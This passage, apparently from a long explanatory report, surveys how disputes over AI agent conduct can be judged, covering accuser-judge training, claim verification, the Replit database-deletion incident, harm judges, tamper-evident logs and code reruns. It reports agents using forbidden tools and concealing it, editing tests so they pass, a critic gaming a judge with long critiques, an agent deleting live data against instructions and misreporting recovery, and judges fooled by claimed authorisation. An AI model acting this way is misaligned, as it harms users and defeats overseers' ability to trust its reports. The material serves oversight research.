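The proof compares the scores of a truthful report and a false one. If the agent is innocent, the truthful report should score 0 and a false accusation −c, a gap of c. If the agent is guilty, the gap is 2c. Errors can lower the truthful report's score by up to ε and raise the false report's score by up to ε, so the gap is at least c − 2ε, which is positive only if ε is below c/2. With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, clearing an innocent agent scores at least −0.4 and framing it at most −0.6. With ε = 0.6, clearing it could score −0.6 and framing it −0.4, so the accuser would score higher by lying.

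A truthful accuser isn't enough to make the agent honest. The theorem also requires that the expected penalty for deception, after allowing for the judge's errors, exceed what the agent gains by appearing better than it is. At least one policy that is best by the true standard must also be honest. If all these conditions hold, both sides behave honestly in every equilibrium, meaning every case where neither could do better by changing its strategy. Training may not reach an equilibrium, however, and Li and colleagues call convergence in practice an open problem.

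### What happened without the string match

To find out which checks mattered, Li and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained the agent and accuser on the question-answering task. In the table, a false approval means that the judge model accepted a report it should have rejected, and a false rejection means that it rejected one it should have accepted.

| Design of the check | False approvals | False rejections | Runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool | Correct answers without the tool |
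|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, 8B judge model | 1.92% | 8.79% | 0.00% | 46.79% |
| No string matching | 50.63% | 2.47% | 99.86% | 0.00% |
| No test of whether the evidence implies the link | 4.25% | 9.04% | 0.09% | 41.11% |
| No written reasoning by the judge model | 0.00% | 87.11% | 99.99% | 0.00% |

The 8B model has about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without string matching, it approved about half of the reports it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The agent may have had little reason to stop using the tool because honest conduct no longer protects it from punishment if an accuser can win with made-up passages.

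Besides string matching, it was essential that the judge model reason before scoring a charge. Without that reasoning, it rejected most of the sound charges, and the agent again cheated in nearly every run. The formal test of whether the evidence implies the link mattered much less. A program that finds the quoted words therefore still needs to be paired with a competent reader, who in a dispute could be the human judge.

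Li and colleagues also report the ratio of error to c for each design, which is twice the larger of the two error rates. The limit of c/2 therefore corresponds to an error rate of 25%. The full design meets this limit easily with the 8B judge model but only narrowly with Gemma3-4B, a smaller model with a false rejection rate of 24.27%. However, these rates are averages over the cases that arose in training, while the theorem's ε is the worst error on any possible input. A judge model that is right 98% of the time could still err enough on some inputs to break the condition, and an accuser that learns from its scores has an incentive to find those inputs.

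Quote checking also doesn't make an accuser good at finding offences. Li and colleagues tested an accuser that filed the same kind of charge before the same judge model but never learned from the results. When it faced an agent built on Qwen3-4B, the rate of forbidden tool use was 97.3%, and in 48.5% of runs the agent both used the tool and concealed it. Both figures fell to zero when the accuser trained alongside the agent. An accuser built on a 3B model did about as well against an 8B agent as an 8B accuser did, so the accuser didn't need to match the agent's ability.

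### A critic that wins by writing more

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a critic has too much freedom. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue to a judge that a solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

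In early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The model could already solve somewhat less than two-thirds of the problems when training began, so the critic must have beaten many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning this way. With these limits, the solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked its answers. The judge also stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas without a critic it became steadily easier to fool.

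A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The accuser in Li and colleagues' game has even less room to persuade, since it can give only exact quotations and a reason of at most 38 words. That works for a charge such as "the agent used a forbidden tool". It would work less well for a complicated fraud, which might take more than four passages and one sentence to explain.

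The two games also reward their critics differently. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still earned points only when the judge voted against the solver. An accuser in the other game scores 0 for clearing an innocent agent and is supposed to score −c for framing it, so honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge model makes few enough mistakes. In an actual dispute, it would make sense to reward accusers for withdrawing charges that prove unfounded.

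Kenton and colleagues also found that another debate round could make up for a weaker judge. In that version, the solver could rebut the critic's points before the judge voted. Li and colleagues' game has no rebuttal step, and adding one might help most when the judge is a person who doesn't know the subject.

### A receipt for each claim

A string match works only for claims about exact words. Sanayei and colleagues' verifier, SAURON, applies the same idea to other claims, such as what value a file contains or which of two events came first. Each claim consists of a sentence stating it, one of twelve types, and the location of its source. The type determines what the location must include. For example, a claim about order must cite two different events, and a claim that the record contradicts the saved state must cite both the record and the state.

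In the payment-test case, the claims might look like this:

| Claim | Type | Location | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test now expects $32.43 | Value in the saved state | The test file | A program compares the two values |
| The agent opened the tax code before it edited the test | Order of events | Events 187 and 212 | A program compares their positions |
| The command at event 212 replaced the expected total | Content of a tool call | Event 212 | A separate model reads the command |
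| The final report does not mention the edit | Content of the final response | Event 398 | A separate model reads the report |

When a claim fails, SAURON returns it with a reason, and the investigating model can correct and resubmit it. The system keeps the rejected version, so a later reader can see what the investigator first alleged. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the supporting claims and where to find their sources. A human judge could open one of those sources without reading the rest of the run.

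Claims that something did not happen need more care, because no single passage can prove them. To establish that the agent never used a certain tool, SAURON checks every tool call in the record. It doesn't accept an unsuccessful search as proof, since the investigator may have searched for the wrong words or seen only part of a file. Even this check shows only that the agent did not call a tool by that name, and the agent might have done the same thing another way.

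Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. Two people had independently judged each requirement and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON achieved an overall F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competing verifiers. It found 97% of the requirements the agent had failed, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. A full evaluation cost about $3 per run.

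They then created 637 pairs of records, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. In one kind, they added a sentence to the agent's final message claiming an action the agent never took, while the clean version claimed an action it did take. The strongest competitor, which had the whole record of events but no access to the saved state, caught 84% with 13% false alarms. On faults where the agent's claim contradicted the saved state, it flagged clean records far more often than faulty ones.

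When Sanayei and colleagues switched off claim checking, SAURON's F1 fell by only 0.03, and the evaluation cost 40% less. Sending the exact claims to a model instead of checking them mechanically made almost no difference. These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that training failed without string matching. One explanation is that exact claims were rare in SAURON's test and that GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger reader than an 8B model. Another is that SAURON's investigator earned no reward for inventing evidence, whereas the accuser in the training game earned points for every charge that the judge model upheld.

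An accuser in a dispute may be closer to the second situation, especially if its developer rewards it for successful charges. Mechanical checks protect against that with little effort. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults do not show how SAURON would perform against an agent trained to exploit it, and that text an agent writes to sway a verifier can still mislead the model-based checks.

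### What a matched quote leaves unproved

A match proves that the quoted words appear in the record, but not who wrote them. In Li and colleagues' game, the program accepts a passage from anywhere in the record, including the user's request or a web page that the agent opened, so the judge model has to decide whether the behaviour was the agent's own. A program could settle this if the harness labelled each event with its author and the accuser had to cite the event as well as the words. Citing the event would also show which occurrence of a short quotation is meant, because a phrase such as "test passed" might occur dozens of times in a run of 400 events.

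Even when a quotation matches the record, the quoted statement may be false, or the party quoting it may have left out a line that changes its meaning. The accused can point to the missing line if it has access to the record and a chance to reply.

Someone still has to judge whether a quotation supports the charge. The accuser and the accused can both quote event 398 accurately, one to show that the agent hid the edit and the other to show that it reported the result. Motive is even harder to prove by quotation, because few real logs contain an explicit statement of it. In Li and colleagues' role-playing tasks, the accuser could do so because the researchers had told the agent in its work log that it had "intentionally miscalculated tax returns to trigger audits".

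The parties may also agree on every quotation and still interpret the charge differently. SAURON's verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed each of these and found that all but three were disagreements about what the requirement meant, not what the evidence showed. In 34 cases, SAURON marked a requirement as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators thought the agent had satisfied it overall. The parties could disagree in the same way about the shop owner's request to "fix the failing payment test."

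## Who wrote the record: transcripts, tool-call logs and the state left behind

A quote can match a transcript exactly and still be false, so its weight as evidence depends on who wrote the words. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database and then told him that he could not get it back. The statement was wrong, because the customer restored the data, but a program checking the quote would have found it in the transcript word for word.

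### How much of the record the accused controls

A judge can rank the parts of a record by how much control the accused had over their contents. The table starts with the part the accused controlled most.

| Part of the record | Who determines its contents | What it establishes in the payment-test case |
|---|---|---|
| The accused's own statements | The accused | The agent reported at event 398 that the test passes |
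| Commands | The accused chooses them and the harness logs them | The agent issued a command at event 212 to change the expected total |
| Results from other programs | The program that ran; the harness files its output | The test passed after the edit |
| State | The agent and anyone else with access to the files | The test file now contains $32.43 |

A command is better evidence than a statement because issuing a command is an act, or at least an attempt at one. A result is usually better still, since another program produced it. However, an agent can run a command that only prints "all tests passed", and the harness will record those words as a tool result even though the agent wrote them. A party that quotes a result should therefore also quote the command that produced it.

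The judge can read the state without relying on the harness's account, but an agent can write false statements there too. If the agent saves an invented sales report, the judge can be certain that the report exists, but the agent is still the only source for its figures.

In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested whether readers keep track of who wrote their evidence. They gave three AI models the records of short runs by a coding agent and asked them to name the fault the agent had worked on and quote their evidence. The models named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. A program that labelled each quotation by its author attributed 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations to something other than the agent's own words. The models' own labels put those shares 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. Five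 people who labelled a sample of 100 quotations agreed with the program on 82.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, posted updates as he built an application with Replit's agent. On 18 July 2025 he wrote that the agent had deleted his company's database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. In a long confession reported by Tom's Hardware, the agent said it had "panicked", run database commands without permission and "destroyed all production data".

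Part of the confession was wrong. The agent had also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version, was impossible. The next day he reported that the rollback had worked. He could have checked this sooner, because Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account. A judge should treat an admission as carefully as a denial, since a language model can be wrong about what it did in both cases.

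The published evidence settles some questions about the incident and leaves others open:

| Question | Published evidence | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete live data? | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | That it did |
| Was the loss permanent? | Lemkin recovered the data | That it was not |
| How much did the agent delete? | Fortune gives records for more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, without saying who counted them | Little; a count from the restored database would settle it |
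| Had Lemkin forbidden the change? | Lemkin's account and the agent's admission | Probably that he had; the full transcript would settle it |
| Did the agent invent data? | Lemkin's account of false reports and 4,000 fictional people | Nothing beyond his word; the database and test logs would settle it |
| Why did it delete the data? | The agent's statement that it panicked | Nothing |

Masad's confirmation is stronger evidence than the agent's confession because he ran the company that operated the system and had a strong incentive to deny the story if he could. But it is still testimony, and neither Fortune nor The Register cites a tool-call log.

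Later accounts have linked the invented data to the deletion. Ng and colleagues write that the agent created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide what it had done to the database. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He mentioned the 4,000 fictional people separately, in a video about other errors. A report in the AI Incident Database also connects the false reports and test results to bugs in the code. If the fictional records were older than the deletion, the agent could not have created them to conceal it. Timestamps in the database would probably show which came first.

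Similarly, the recovered data proves that the rollback statement was false but not that the agent lied. Fortune reports that Lemkin himself allowed that the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known that recovery was possible.

### One judge for the transcript and another for the state

Lemkin believed the transcript until the state contradicted it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how often the transcript reveals harm that the state doesn't, and the reverse. The study used one AI model as the judge, with the same definition of harm each time, and varied what it could see. The transcript judge received the task, every tool call and the agent's final message. The state judge saw none of the agent's actions or messages, but could use read-only tools to inspect what the agent had left behind. A combined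 judge had both the transcript and the tools.

They used three sets of runs. In two, an agent worked with files or in a web browser, and a separate check of the system established whether harm had occurred. The third, OS-Harm, consists of recordings of agents operating a desktop computer, which people had labelled safe or harmful.

| Set of runs | Real harms | Caught by both judges | State judge alone | Transcript judge alone | Neither |
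|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tasks | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser tasks | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state judge therefore caught 78% of the harms and the transcript judge caught 60%. Counting a run as harmful when either judge flagged it raised the share caught to 86%.

The state judge did especially well in the browser, where a log of clicks shows little of their effects. In one run the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that the agent had saved a card, but not that the user's own card was gone. Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught came from OS-Harm. In those eight, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction without changing anything the state judge could find. One of the other two may be an error in the answer key, because the suspicious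 entries seem to have been on the computer before the agent started.

Both judges missed some harms. In one run the agent deleted documents, and the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The transcript contained the deletion command, but the transcript judge did not recognise it as harmful. A copy of the files from before the run would have helped the state judge.

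Each file task came with a simple program, written in advance, that checked for the harm, for example by looking for a stolen file at a particular location. These programs caught only 8 of the 44 harms, compared with 39 for the state judge and 30 for the transcript judge. Setia and colleagues had deliberately varied the file names, locations and formats, so the result is better evidence of how easily an agent can avoid a narrow check than of how often agents do so.

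Along with its extra catches, the state judge raised 14 false alarms on the 86 harmless OS-Harm recordings, compared with 6 for the transcript judge. Flagging a run whenever either judge flagged it produced 15. Some of the 14 may have been real harms, because the people who labelled OS-Harm worked from the agent's trajectory and could have missed harm visible only elsewhere. The "state" for these runs consisted of recorded screens and files, so the judge could not explore the computer itself. In the browser, the state judge raised no false alarms but gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 runs.

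### Why seeing both sources did not help more

The combined judge caught 102 of the 127 harms, slightly more than the state judge's 99 but fewer than the 109 caught by at least one of the two separate judges. It raised 14 false alarms on OS-Harm, so it was barely more accurate on harmless runs. According to the paper's abstract, the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but in the detailed counts this is true only for the browser tasks.

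Setia and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the judge investigated less when it was also given an account of what happened. On the OS-Harm recordings, the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls and the combined judge made 12.6, although both had the same tools and budget. For calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 18.5 and 7.4. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the same model cleared the agent when it could also read the transcript.

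These judges were models, and people may behave differently, but a shop owner who reads two fluent arguments before opening the files could easily stop looking too soon. The owner could inspect the state first, or ask someone who has not read the arguments to do it. Comparing two separate verdicts also helps identify which runs need more review. When Setia and colleagues set aside the OS-Harm runs on which the transcript and state judges disagreed, the error rate fell from 20% to 15%, with 84% of the runs still decided. A human could review the rest. Using two judges cost about 1.7 times as much as using the combined judge.

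### When the instructions say that everything is authorised

A transcript also contains text from whoever instructed the agent, and that text can influence a judge. Setia and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which an agent copied private files. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each task and ran each version three times, for 30 runs in all. Within each task, the same harmful command produced the same result in every run.

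In one version, the instructions asked the agent to confirm afterwards that the operation had gone as specified, and the transcript judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. Another version made the same request but added that the agent was working in an isolated lab, for a lead security engineer, as part of an authorised procedure. The transcript judge caught the harm in 1 of 6 runs of that version. The state judge never saw the instructions and caught the harm in all 6 runs of every version.

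The drop from 4 to 1 is not statistically significant. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the wording had no effect (p = 0.24). The change came entirely from one of the two tasks, where the judge went from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 (p = 0.10). The agents also sometimes ran extra commands to check their work, which gave the judge more reassuring material.

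A separate analysis of the transcript judge's reasons suggests that the effect may be real. In 52% of the file and browser runs where the judge missed harm, its reasons included that the agent had acted as instructed. The same kind of reason appeared in only 1 of the 35 cases where it correctly found harm. These counts come from a keyword search, and nobody checked each passage by hand.

Ignoring the instructions also has a drawback. A judge who sees only the state cannot be fooled by a false claim of authorisation, but also cannot give the accused credit when the authorisation was real.

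### How a hash chain exposes later changes

All of these comparisons assume that nobody altered the record after the run. A common way to protect a log is to link its entries in a hash chain. Even a tiny change to a text changes its hash, the short code calculated from it. Ng and colleagues give the rule for a chain as

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1})

Here e_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and h_{i−1} is the code of the previous entry. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous code.

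This example uses three entries from the payment-test log, with invented four-character codes in place of the much longer real ones. In this example, someone later changes the second entry so that the agent appears to have read the test file without editing it.

| Entry | Original content | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the tax-calculation code | 7c1e | 7c1e |
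| 2 | Replaces 32.44 with 32.43 in the test file | b920 | 04da |
| 3 | "The payment test now passes" | 5f83 | e16b |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recalculates its code gets 04da, which does not match the stored b920. Replacing b920 with 04da moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose stored code was calculated from b920. The forger can recalculate that code too and produce a chain with no mismatches. But the last code is now e16b, so anyone who kept a copy of the original last code, 5f83, will know that the log has changed. This check works only if someone outside the operator's control receives the latest code before the dispute begins.

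Some systems calculate the codes with a secret key, so a forger without it cannot rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a log by changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping two entries, inserting a random code, and forging an entry together with the link that follows it. Verification caught all 500 attempts. The tests did not include removing entries from the end. In a simple chain, that leaves a shorter log that still verifies unless someone outside holds the latest code. An operator who holds the key can also alter entries and rebuild the chain.

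An operator can delete private data from a log without breaking its chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries, so the links remain intact. A judge could then confirm that an entry existed but could not read its contents.

These methods are older than AI agents. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach arranged the codes in a tree, so that the keeper of a log can prove the log contains a given entry without handing over the whole log. For a log of 400 events, such a proof needs about nine codes. Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, uses the same kind of tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. Outsiders can check that each new version of a log only adds entries to the previous one, which makes it hard for the keeper to change past entries or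 show different versions to different people.

### False records with an intact chain

A hash chain protects whatever the harness wrote, including falsehoods. Dai and colleagues added a chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote, yet the chain verified in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

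Records can be incomplete without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. Rejected calls don't change any files, so they leave no trace in the final state either. If one of them attempted something forbidden, the accuser would have no record of it to quote.

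Careful reading is a poor substitute for a complete record because it does not reliably detect tampering. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records, then asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with the records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, with each verdict decided by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

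*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a log cannot establish its own completeness. Suppose an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. If it also sent a forbidden email without logging it, the log would be the same, including its signatures and hashes. Anyone who relies on the log alone must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. Whether that verdict clears or convicts the agent, it will be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is that the evidence is inconclusive.

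The accuser therefore needs only one authentic entry to prove that the agent edited a test, while the accused needs a record that would have captured every edit to prove that it never did. However, the proof assumes that the agent and its operator may omit actions but never invent them. The false sentences in Dai and colleagues' experiment show that a harness can both omit actions and invent them, so even a damning entry needs supporting evidence if someone has reason to distrust the harness.

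### A second writer outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, which they call a ledger. Separate software writes it at two points the harness cannot avoid. One part copies every message between the harness and the model, and the other notes every program that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was added or changed.

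The comparison exposed all 28 records that aider had falsified. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before collecting the records. The program found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found 15 from which SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals, until the researchers added exceptions for text that the harnesses legitimately left out or wrote themselves.

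They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false passages that would escape detection. It never succeeded with newly written text, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run worked. A one-line change that let each genuine sentence count only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

A harness can pass false information to the model as well as to the judge. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues altered test results before the model saw them, so that a failed test appeared to have passed. The copied messages contained the false result because the model had received it. The other part of the ledger recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the alteration in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Without the exit code, a judge could wrongly convict an agent of lying when it had honestly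 reported the result it received.

The ledger holds a program's exit code but not everything the program printed, and the recorded runs lasted at most seven minutes, far less than many real ones. The operator also controls the ledger, so if the operator is under suspicion, the judge needs a copy from someone else. The company that provides the model may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

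A record from an independent source can still leave doubt about who acted. In an invented case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on that email remains open until another record identifies the sender.

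### Signed receipts for tool calls

Some designs produce a signed receipt for each action, which is easier to give to a judge than a complete ledger. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools issues a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. If the agent reports five results and the receipt records three, a program detects the mismatch. The program also detects calls that the agent invented, which have no receipt, and calls that the agent omitted.

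That design guards against a dishonest model, but the judge still has to trust the software that signs the receipts. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign them instead. For example, a bank could sign a receipt for a payment an agent ordered, and neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without the bank's key.

Such receipts cover only actions that reach a service that issues them. The payment-test agent edited a file on the shop's own computer, so no outside party received anything. To document that edit, the owner would need software on the computer that logged file changes separately from the harness, and a copy of the test file from before the run.

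## Running the code again

When a dispute is about what a program does, the judge can also run the program again. Both sides should commit to a prediction before the run, because afterwards either could invent an explanation that fits the result. Someone then restores the files as they were at the relevant moment, runs the disputed code and compares the result with the predictions.

The code should be rerun in a sandbox that neither AI controls. A sandbox is a disposable copy of the environment with no access to real systems, so a program accused of deleting customer records can't delete real records again during the rerun.

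### The payment test, run against both totals

In the payment-test case, the owner has the altered test, which expects $32.43, and the program as the agent left it. A copy of the files from before the run contains the original test, which expects $32.44. Running the program against each test can produce four pairs of results.

| Original test ($32.44) | Altered test ($32.43) | What the pair supports |
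|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test passes only because of the edit; which total is right remains open |
| Passes | Fails | The program now returns $32.44, so the report that the test passes is wrong for the saved files |
| Passes | Passes | The edit was unnecessary; the test may ignore small differences, or the program's result may vary |
| Fails | Fails | The program returns some other total, or the restored environment differs from the original |

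Here the original test fails and the altered one passes, because the program still returns $32.43. This confirms that the edit made the test pass. It doesn't help the owner tell whether the edit was cheating or an honest correction, since the result would be the same either way.

A rerun is more useful when the two accounts predict different results. Suppose the agent had left the test alone and changed the program, which now returns $32.44. The accuser says the agent added a special case for this one order, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's unsolvable tasks. The accused says it changed the program to calculate tax on the whole order. The existing test passes either way, but the owner can settle the question by running the program once on an order of ten items at $9.99. If the program calculates tax on the whole order, the tax is $8.24 and the total is $108.14. If it still rounds the tax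 on each item to $0.82, the total is $108.10.

### Changes that a passing suite misses

SilentSwap, a set of altered software projects from Sun and colleagues, has 100 projects with five changes in each. Each change alters a documented behaviour, but every existing test still passes because none includes an input that would expose the change.

AI models made the changes, working in three roles. A selector chose a documented behaviour that a concrete input could test. A builder edited the program and wrote a new test for that behaviour. A checker rejected edits that affected anything else. The researchers kept a change only if the new test passed on the original program and failed on the edited one.

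They then checked that each new test failed only when its own change was present. The test had to pass with no changes, fail with its own change alone, pass with the other four, and fail with all five. An accuser can use this design by undoing only the disputed edit and showing that a failing test passes again. Two human reviewers independently assessed the descriptions of the changes and agreed on 468 of the 500.

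A judge who cleared a program whenever its existing tests passed would miss all 500 changes, because passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they cover. The accuser's best evidence is a specific input, the result the documentation requires for it, and the result the program gives. The owner can run the program on that input without knowing how to read the code.

Sun and colleagues also measured how well eight models could find the changes by searching and reading the code. The models had the documentation and knew that each project contained exactly five changes. Three metrics, each from 0 to 1, scored their answers:

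- The localization score measures how closely the lines a model named overlap with the lines that changed. A wrong file or function earns zero for that change.
- Localization correctness gives a project 1 if the model located all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, and 0 for fewer.
- Change correctness gives a project 1 if the model fully described all five changes, 0.5 for four, and 0 for fewer.

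Two other models scored the second and third metrics, and the table gives the average of their scores. The first figure in each cell is for a model that worked from the plain code, and the second is for a model that also had the researchers' tool for grouping related code and matching it to the documentation.

| Model | Localization score | Localization correctness | Change correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
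| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 / 0.708 | 0.510 / 0.605 | 0.678 / 0.710 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 / 0.681 | 0.510 / 0.558 | 0.690 / 0.730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 / 0.671 | 0.428 / 0.570 | 0.598 / 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 / 0.425 | 0.188 / 0.258 | 0.223 / 0.268 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.262 / 0.492 | 0.165 / 0.315 | 0.125 / 0.155 |

A model that explained three out of five changes in every project would score 0 on change correctness, so a score of 0.73 doesn't mean that the model understood 73% of the changes. All eight models ran with their reasoning off or set to low, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

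Even so, a model can miss a change in code it has been given. With the researchers' tool, GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 changes, and in 77 of those cases it had already received the changed code. Running the code on the right input would have exposed the change even if no one had noticed it by reading.

### Where the expected answer comes from

When two versions of a program give different results for the same input, this proves that they differ, but not which one is wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that such evidence is strongest when the expected result follows from the stated requirement. In SilentSwap, the documentation states the expected result. In the payment-test case, the ten-item order shows which rounding rule the program uses, but not which one the tax office requires.

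Many real disputes remain unresolved after the code is run again. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a program that looks for tests on which an AI-written patch behaves differently from the developers' patch. All the AI-written patches had already passed the benchmark's tests. According to Wu and colleagues, people who inspected 77 of the patches that differed judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

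An accuser that writes its own tests can also invent requirements that correct code fails. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software problems and ran those tests on 82,579 patches. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the original bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9.21% of the problems, the best result among 12 agent set-ups.

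In one example, involving the web server Caddy, the agent's test required an error message when a certain setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. Neither the problem description nor the official tests required that message. The agent's test also didn't check the order of some network addresses, which the official tests did check even though the description didn't mention order. The accused should therefore be able to ask where any expected result comes from, including one in an official test.

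The judge also needs to know what software decides whether a test has passed. Wu and colleagues describe Qi and colleagues' audit of early automatic program-repair tools. In one set-up, the program under repair was a PHP interpreter, and the repaired interpreter helped decide whether its own tests passed. A safer rerun uses testing software that the accused did not change. It also lists the result of each test, because an overall success signal can hide tests that never ran.

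### What a faithful rerun holds constant

A rerun can give a different result even if nobody has been dishonest. At least six things need to match the original run.

| What must match | How a mismatch could affect the payment test |
|---|---|
| Code | Someone has since replaced the rounding function |
| Inputs | The order contains different prices or quantities |
| Dependencies | A newer version of an arithmetic library rounds half-cents differently |
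| Clock | A new tax rate took effect between the two runs |
| Random seed | The test creates random orders, and the new ones differ |
| Network responses | The program gets its tax rate from an online service, which has updated it |

The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random values, so the same seed gives the same values in the same order. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the seed can matter. They reran the recorded code, unchanged, from all 71 failed runs in an archive of agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps and users. They counted a run as matching only if two reruns in a row reproduced its printed output, database changes and test results. With the settings they had reconstructed from the archive, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When they also reset the seed before every step, 68 matched.

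Most of the 29 mismatches under the first settings were harmless. In 25 of them, the first difference was in the printed text about when a login token (a temporary credential) would expire. Twenty-four of those reruns still ended with the right database changes and test results, and the other ran out of time. The remaining four mismatches had matching output and test results but different data. A judge who compares only text will therefore reject some good reruns, and even a judge who also compares test results will accept some that left different data.

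Two reruns can match on all three points and still be in different states. Liu and Lu used two methods to rerun one archived run, and both reruns matched the original on every check. They then added the same steps to both reruns, logging out and then writing to a playlist with an earlier login token. The write failed in only one of them, because only there had logging out cancelled the token. None of the three checks covered the list of cancelled tokens.

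Recording a run as it happens makes a rerun much easier. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from a model or tool and supplies the same responses during replay. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the original, for instance because the code has read the current time. A judge then knows where the rerun departed from the log.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a more selective method that replays some responses from the recording and runs the other parts live on new code. The shop owner could use it to keep the agent's recorded messages fixed while running a corrected payment program. Chawla and Koul turned six recorded failures, with simulated model responses, into tests. Each test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and code with harmless changes.

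If the new code makes a request that the original never made, the recording will have no response for it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for such requests. Without one, the party that controls the rerun could choose the response. If a computation is too long to repeat in full, the parties can first narrow their dispute to a single step and rerun only that step.

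### From the rerun back to the original run

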